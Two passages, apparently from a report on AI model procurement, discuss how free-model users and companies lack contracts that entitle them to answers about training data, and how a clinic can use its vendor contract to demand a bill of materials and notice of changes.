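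People who use free models often have no one to negotiate with. They accept a public licence, which typically offers the model without any warranty, and the developer may never learn that they exist. Large companies can be in the same position. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. They could hire engineers to test the models, but they had no contract that entitled them to answers about the training data. A company can sometimes improve its bargaining position by using the same model through a paid host, though the host may know no more about the model's history than its customers do.

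The clinic does have a contract with its vendor, so it can make payment depend on a bill of materials that marks unknown entries as unknown, and on notice before any part of the product changes. It can also ask the vendor to start from the laboratory's original model. The laboratory might then be the only upstream developer whose work the vendor had to ask about. If the laboratory sells support for the model, the vendor could buy a contract that obliges the laboratory to answer.
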